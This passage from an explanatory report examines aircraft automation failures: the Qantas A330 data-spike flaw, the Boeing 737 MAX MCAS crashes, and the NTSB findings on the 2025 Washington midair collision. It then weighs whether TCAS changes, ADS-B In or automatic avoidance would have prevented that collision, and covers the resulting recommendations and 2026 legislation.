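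It was also the only such event in 28 million flight hours, a rate low enough to meet the certification standard for a failure of that severity. The ATSB still considered the flaw a significant threat to the people on board, and Airbus redesigned the algorithm. The maker of the data unit agreed to improve the unit's tests for its own faults.

Engineers had missed the flaw for more than 15 years. They had introduced the algorithm to correct a problem found in flight testing, but did not test it with repeated spikes because nobody had seen a unit produce them. In 2006 the same unit on the same aircraft produced spikes, along with false stall warnings for half an hour. The computers filtered out all the spikes, so the aircraft flew normally and nobody noticed the flaw.

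### The Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor, again and again

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when the nose was pointing too high. It lowered the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the large fixed-looking surface on the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees per activation. The stabiliser then stayed in that position until the pilots moved it back. If they did and the angle of attack still appeared too high, MCAS started again a few seconds later.

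The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 28 October 2018 mechanics in Bali fitted a replacement sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. Global News reports that the sensor was 21 degrees out of alignment. *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that a Florida repair shop had miscalibrated it and that the FAA later revoked the shop's certificate. Investigators could not establish whether anyone had tested the sensor properly after fitting it.

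On the next flight, the crew received airspeed, altitude and stall warnings soon after takeoff. MCAS then began to push the nose down. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* says the two pilots regained control with the help of a third pilot travelling in the cockpit. They used two switches to cut electrical power to the stabiliser and flew on to Jakarta.

The following morning, the same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610 with another crew, who met the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots repeatedly moved the stabiliser back with the switches on their control columns but did not cut its power. Eventually their corrections became too small, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

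The pilots therefore had a way to stop MCAS, but nobody had told them MCAS existed, either in the flight manual or in training. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, a failure they already knew how to handle. But a runaway stabiliser typically moves continuously, whereas MCAS stopped and started, and the crew had several other alerts to deal with. AVweb's *Lion Air* lists Boeing's incorrect assumptions about the pilots' response among the design faults in Indonesia's final report.

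According to Bellamy (2019), the accident report on Lion Air Flight 610 made 89 findings, covering maintenance, training and certification as well as design, and named no single cause. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes the report's nine contributing factors, one of which was MCAS's reliance on a single sensor.

After the crash, Boeing reminded airlines how to cut power to the stabiliser. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 gave a false reading shortly after takeoff. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault, while the US National Transportation Safety Board thought a bird strike more likely. MCAS pushed the nose down, and this crew did use the cut-out switches. They then had to move the stabiliser by hand with a wheel, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. They restored the power,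 MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

Authorities grounded the 737 MAX worldwide. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and to stay off if they disagree. It now activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, with new pilot training.

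### Which safeguards made the difference?

| | A330 in 2008 | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Three, with a gap in the cross-check | One | Two, which must agree |
| Limit on each action | 10 degrees of elevator, for about two seconds | 2.5 degrees of stabiliser, which stayed in place | The pilots can always counter it with the control column |
| Repetition | Two dives, after which stall protection was off | No limit | One activation for each high angle of attack |
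| Override | None for two or three seconds, then normal control | Trim switches for a moment, cut-out switches for good | The control column, as well as the switches |
| What pilots knew | They knew of stall protection, but nobody knew of the flaw | Nothing before the first crash | Covered in the manual and in training |

The number of sensors only partly explains why one aircraft landed and the others crashed. The A330 had three sensors and still acted on false data from one. Whether the automation kept acting on false data mattered more. Pilots could recover from a single MCAS activation, and the Lion Air crew recovered from more than 20 before the crash. The A330's computers soon rejected their own calculations and gave up part of their authority.

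Auto ACAS, the experimental fighter system, limits each escape to 4.5 seconds. This would prevent a long unwanted manoeuvre, but a short one can also do harm. The A330's elevator command lasted less than two seconds and pushed people towards the ceiling at −0.8 g. The strongest nose-down escape in Auto ACAS is milder, at −0.5 g, and fighter pilots are strapped in. Limiting each manoeuvre is also not enough if the system can start again, as MCAS could after each activation.

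The fighter system's integrity checks would catch some faults but not others. Its coded messages and test calculations can reveal a unit that has stopped working properly, and its algorithm discards old position reports. But the faulty unit on the Qantas aircraft was still running, and its angle-of-attack values were recent and marked as valid. Similarly, a recent, correctly formatted but false position report from another aircraft could pass the fighter's checks, unless the fighter also compared it with its own radar, which Auto ACAS uses only as a fallback.

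### Where the comparison breaks down

In one respect, MCAS was much easier to make safe than a collision avoidance system. It adjusted how the aircraft handled in a rare situation, so it stayed inactive on nearly every flight. If its two sensors disagree, it can switch itself off and the pilots can carry on without it. A collision avoidance system that switched itself off whenever its data were doubtful would sometimes fail to warn pilots of a real aircraft.

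On the Airbus and the Boeings, an onboard fault corrupted one source while at least one other still gave the correct value, so a better comparison of the sources could expose the error. At Washington the false signal came from outside the aircraft, so three TCAS units on board would all have received it and might all have treated the intruder as real. To find the error, the system would have needed a different kind of evidence, such as the controllers' radar, which showed nothing there.

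## Would more automation have prevented the 2025 Washington collision?

Letting the autopilot fly resolution advisories (RAs) would not have been enough to prevent the collision, because the jet's TCAS II never issued one. The system gives no RAs close to the ground. In simulations of the accident, a newer system that could issue RAs down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 90%, with pilots flying the manoeuvre. The bill that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 would instead require equipment that shows pilots nearby traffic.

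### The last two and a half minutes

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Eagle CRJ700 regional jet with 64 people on board was approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport. A US Army UH-60L Black Hawk was flying south along the Potomac River on a published helicopter route. Its three crew members were on a check flight with night vision goggles. The controller had asked the jet's crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, which took the jet across the helicopter route.

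The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what followed. The times come from the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 min 32 s | The jet's crew disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand from then on. |
| 1 min 57 s | The controller tells the helicopter crew about a jet "circling" to runway 33, but the helicopter's recording lacks that word. The instructor pilot reports the traffic in sight and asks to keep clear of it visually. |
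| 26 s | A conflict alert appears on the controller's display. |
| 20 s | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight. |
| 19 s | The jet's TCAS II announces "Traffic, traffic". |
| 17 s | The controller tells the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet. Someone in the helicopter presses a radio switch for 0.8 seconds and blocks the instruction. |
| 15 s | The instructor again reports an aircraft in sight. |
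| 1 s | The jet's pilots pull up hard. |
| 0 s | The aircraft collide about 278 feet above the river, killing all 67 people. |

The instructor was probably looking at the wrong aircraft. Five were approaching from the south in the dark, and the crew had missed the word that would have told them the airliner they hit was turning towards a different runway. The helicopter was also above the route's 200-foot limit there, but its altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low because of errors within the permitted tolerances.

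One controller was handling both the aeroplanes and the helicopters, although staff were available to split the work. The NTSB's chair, Homendy (2026), told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" earlier that evening, when he had ten aircraft. He had 12 in the last 90 seconds before the collision.

The controller also had an automated conflict alert. It was audible during 18 of his transmissions in the half-hour before the collision, and it looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. The NTSB cites an estimate that 81–87% of such alerts are nuisances. When the alert sounded for this conflict, he responded within about six seconds, but he asked a question instead of giving a warning and an instruction to turn or climb.

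In its probable cause, the NTSB first cited the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failing to act on warnings about it. It also cited the reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, the helicopter crew's failure to do so, the overloaded control tower and the Army's failure to tell its pilots about altimeter error. It listed the limits of the collision avoidance equipment as a contributing factor.

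### Why the jet's crew received no instruction

TCAS II withholds all RAs below 900 feet above the ground when an aircraft is descending, and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) describes these limits as a compromise to reduce nuisance alerts. When engineers set them, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off could trigger RAs in aircraft coming in to land. Many transponders now report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody has lowered the limits.

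The jet was at 448 feet when its crew heard the traffic advisory (TA). The announcement did not give the helicopter's direction, and the airline had trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a TA alone. About six seconds later the jet would have been below 400 feet, where TCAS II also stops announcing TAs aloud.

At a higher altitude, a traffic advisory (TA) turns into a resolution advisory (RA) if the threat grows. The airliner was too low for this, so the crew could not tell from the TA how serious the threat was. The NTSB asked five of the airline's pilots about the height limits, and only one knew the height below which the system stops issuing RAs.

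The helicopter had neither TCAS nor a built-in traffic display. Its transponder replied to the jet's TCAS II, but incorrect settings kept it from broadcasting its position by ADS-B. The NTSB concluded that the missing broadcasts did not contribute to the accident, because the jet had no ADS-B In to receive them and the controller's radar was tracking the helicopter anyway.

The helicopter crew had two tablets with a navigation app, at least one of them connected to a portable ADS-B receiver. This setup could have warned them of the jet 48 seconds before the collision. However, their helmets could not receive the tablets' sound, and other pilots in the battalion said they did not watch their tablets on these low routes because flying took all their attention.

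### More information for the pilots

The investigators worked out when different equipment would have alerted each crew.

| Equipment | Time before collision | Spoken alert |
|---|---|---|
| Jet with TCAS II, as it was | 19 seconds | "Traffic, traffic" |
| Jet with ACAS Xa, as now specified | About 27 seconds | "Traffic, traffic" |
| Jet with an ADS-B In display | 59 seconds, then 35 seconds | Direction and distance, for example "12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" |
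| Helicopter with the tablet's alerts | 48 seconds | Direction, distance and height, if the crew could have heard it |

ADS-B In could have detected the helicopter even though it was not broadcasting, because ground stations rebroadcast radar positions to aircraft that can receive them. But no certified ADS-B In product was available for the CRJ700 at the time.

The extra 40 seconds would have let the jet's crew search before their busiest moment. When the TA came, they were lining up with a short runway at night in gusty wind. The NTSB had two of the airline's crews fly the same approach in a simulator and told them to look for traffic for five seconds when a TA sounded. One crew ended up too high, and the captain decided to abandon the landing. Both pilots in that crew rated the workload at 7 out of 10, which is labeled intolerable on the scale. The other captain said he looked to the right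 only because he knew about the accident, and would otherwise have had to search both sides.

More automation would probably have helped the helicopter crew more than the jet's crew. The helicopter crew believed they could see the jet, so a simple traffic warning might only have reinforced their mistake, whereas a display showing an aircraft turning across their path could have corrected it.

Homendy has said that the collision would not have happened if both aircraft had been equipped with ADS-B In, according to Associated Press' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). The simulations do not establish this, because they show when the alerts would have sounded but not what the pilots would have done. One of the airline's captains told investigators that if he received a traffic advisory on this approach, he would look for the traffic but still trust the controller. FAA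 guidance also says these displays are not meant for departing from a clearance. Better information would probably have helped, but each crew would still have had to notice it, believe it and choose a manoeuvre.

### Instructions at a lower altitude

With an RA, the jet's crew would not have had to choose a manoeuvre themselves. MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the accident at least 100 times for each combination of equipment, varying the sensor errors each time. The simulated pilots ignored TAs but followed every RA after five seconds, or after three seconds if the RA changed.

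| Change | Reduction in the risk of an NMAC |
|---|---|
| TCAS II in the jet, with RAs down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa in the jet, with RAs down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr in the helicopter, with the jet's height limits unchanged | More than 50% |

ACAS Xa has the same height limits as TCAS II, so installing it without lowering those limits would have given the jet's crew an earlier traffic advisory but still no resolution advisory.

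Suppose the jet's crew had received a climb RA 15 seconds before the collision, the shortest warning TCAS II now gives. The recorded heights imply that the jet was descending at about 8 feet per second. By a rough calculation, a pilot who responded after five seconds, accelerated upward at 0.25 g and climbed at 1,500 feet per minute would have passed about 260 feet above the point of collision. A ten-second delay would have reduced that to just under 100 feet. Both figures assume that the engines could deliver climb power at once, which is optimistic for a jet about to land.

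The exact height limit matters too. The jet dropped below 400 feet about 13 seconds before the collision, but was still above 300 feet one second before it.

The 90% figure depends on the pilots obeying the RA. The NTSB thinks this crew probably would have, because the airline trained its pilots to put an RA ahead of a controller's instruction. In the radar study by Londner and Moss, crews on parallel approaches rarely obeyed RAs that opposed their descent, but many could see the other aircraft. The jet's crew did not see the helicopter until the last second, so they might have been much more likely to comply.

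Lower limits would also produce more unneeded RAs. Between late 2021 and the end of 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters near Reagan National came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. Only some of those encounters would trigger an RA, but even a small share could lead to many abandoned landings and teach crews to ignore the alert. Crews could also get false RAs, like those at the same airport in March 2025, much closer to the ground. ACAS Xa should perform better than TCAS II because it produces fewer nuisance alerts, but the simulations covered only this one encounter, so they do not show how often it would interrupt a safe landing.

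The draft version of ACAS Xr also stops giving advice at low altitude. Its cut-off is 200 feet, the maximum altitude on that part of the route, so a helicopter crew who kept to the published limit would have received no RA. The laboratory said that lowering the cut-off to 100 feet would significantly increase the benefit.

### Automatic manoeuvres near the ground

Airbus's AP/FD TCAS function would not have helped even if the jet had carried it, because there was no RA to fly and the autopilot had been off for more than two minutes. To prevent the collision, automation would have needed RAs at low altitude and the authority to take control from a pilot flying by hand, as Auto GCAS does in a fighter.

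With both, automation could have saved a crew who were too busy to react. In the rough calculation above, an automatic climb that began after three seconds would have gained about 330 feet, compared with 260 for a prompt pilot and just under 100 for a slow one. A slow response is plausible, since one captain in the simulator said he had "very little spare capacity" when the TA came.

An aircraft at 300 feet has little room for a wrong manoeuvre, because a descent at 1,500 feet per minute would reach the ground in 12 seconds. Below about 1,100 feet, TCAS II already withholds resolution advisories to descend, and an automatic system would need the same restriction.

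A climb is safer but still has risks. A jet on final approach is slow, with its wheels and flaps down, so automation that raised the nose without adding thrust could bring it close to a stall. The climb could also take the jet towards other traffic. According to Homendy, the controller had just cleared another aircraft for immediate takeoff from runway 1, which crosses runway 33. A crew who had heard that clearance could allow for it, but a collision avoidance system would respond to the other aircraft only once it detected a threat.

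The helicopter had even fewer options for avoiding the collision. Climbing could have taken it into the jet's path, descending would have taken it towards the water, and turning could have taken it towards obstacles on the shore. Its crew had been pointing out cranes to each other less than three minutes before the collision. In NASA's simulator study of ACAS Xr, pilots who stopped automatic manoeuvres also did so mainly because they were close to the ground.

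For this encounter, the strongest case is for issuing resolution advisories (RAs) at low altitude and having the pilot fly them. In the simulations, this removed most of the risk. Automating the response would help protect against slow crews, but it would also turn every false or unneeded RA into a sudden manoeuvre a few hundred feet above the ground. Before automating it, engineers would need to know how often such RAs occur.

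### The recommendations and the replies

The most direct remedy was to close the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport, which needed no new equipment. In March 2025 the NTSB urged the FAA to do this whenever aircraft were landing on runway 33 or taking off in the opposite direction. Three days later the FAA removed that stretch from its charts altogether.

The final report made 50 more recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Those about collision avoidance equipment fall mostly under the first two remedies:

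- **Information:** Every aircraft that must have ADS-B Out should also have ADS-B In, with alerts the pilots can hear. TAs should announce where the traffic is, and displays should show which way it is moving. The military should meet the same ADS-B In requirement.
- **Instructions:** New and existing airliners should have ACAS X. The FAA should study whether ACAS Xa can safely give alerts at lower altitudes and, if so, require the change. RTCA, the standards body, should finish the ACAS Xr standard, and the FAA should then require the system on helicopters in the busiest airspace.

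None of the 50 recommendations asks for an automatic avoidance manoeuvre.

In September 2026 the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 replies unacceptable. One was the reply on ADS-B In (Ryan 2026, in the AVweb article *NTSB*). The FAA had not said whether it would propose a rule. It had reviewed helicopter routes in four major cities and was reviewing them in six more.

The FAA has changed its position on ADS-B In several times. In November 2024, two months before the collision, it told the NTSB that existing ADS-B rules were adequate. At the NTSB's hearing in July 2025, a senior FAA official said the agency supported requiring ADS-B In. In December 2026, the FAA said that its administrator and the transportation secretary supported such technology, and that it would review the bill's text.

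The Air Line Pilots Association, a US pilots' union, wants the law to require ADS-B In. It also wants the equipment built into the flight deck, with visual and audible alerts, because it does not consider portable devices a substitute (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). The unused tablets in the Black Hawk support that view. The union wants military aircraft to broadcast their positions and receive those of other aircraft, under FAA rules.

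The military has been more reluctant to broadcast its aircraft's positions. In its procedures, the Army brigade told crews on sensitive missions not to use ADS-B Out or change transponder modes in flight. Its commander told the NTSB that changing modes kept pilots' eyes inside the cockpit for too long, but according to the helicopter's manual it takes two button presses.

### What the bill would require

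The House and Senate had passed competing bills, the ALERT Act and the ROTOR Act. On 17 November 2026, the leaders of their transportation committees agreed on terms for civil aircraft, including a requirement that aircraft with ADS-B Out also carry ADS-B In. On 7 December, they announced a compromise that also covers the military.

The bill would require all civil and military aircraft in crowded airspace to have equipment that helps pilots locate nearby aircraft, except on special high-security missions, the Associated Press reports. The committee leaders expected to attach it to a large year-end package, probably the government funding package, with a vote likely that week. The bill was not law as of 7 December.

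The requirement is meant to give crews better information. The announced terms do not transfer control from pilots to automation, and a crew who saw a threat on the new display would still have to decide what to do.

The Black Hawk was on a training flight when the collision happened, but the Army classed the flight as sensitive under its procedures because the crew was training on routes and landing sites used for real missions. If the military can apply the exception for high-security missions that broadly, a similar flight might still not have to carry the equipment.
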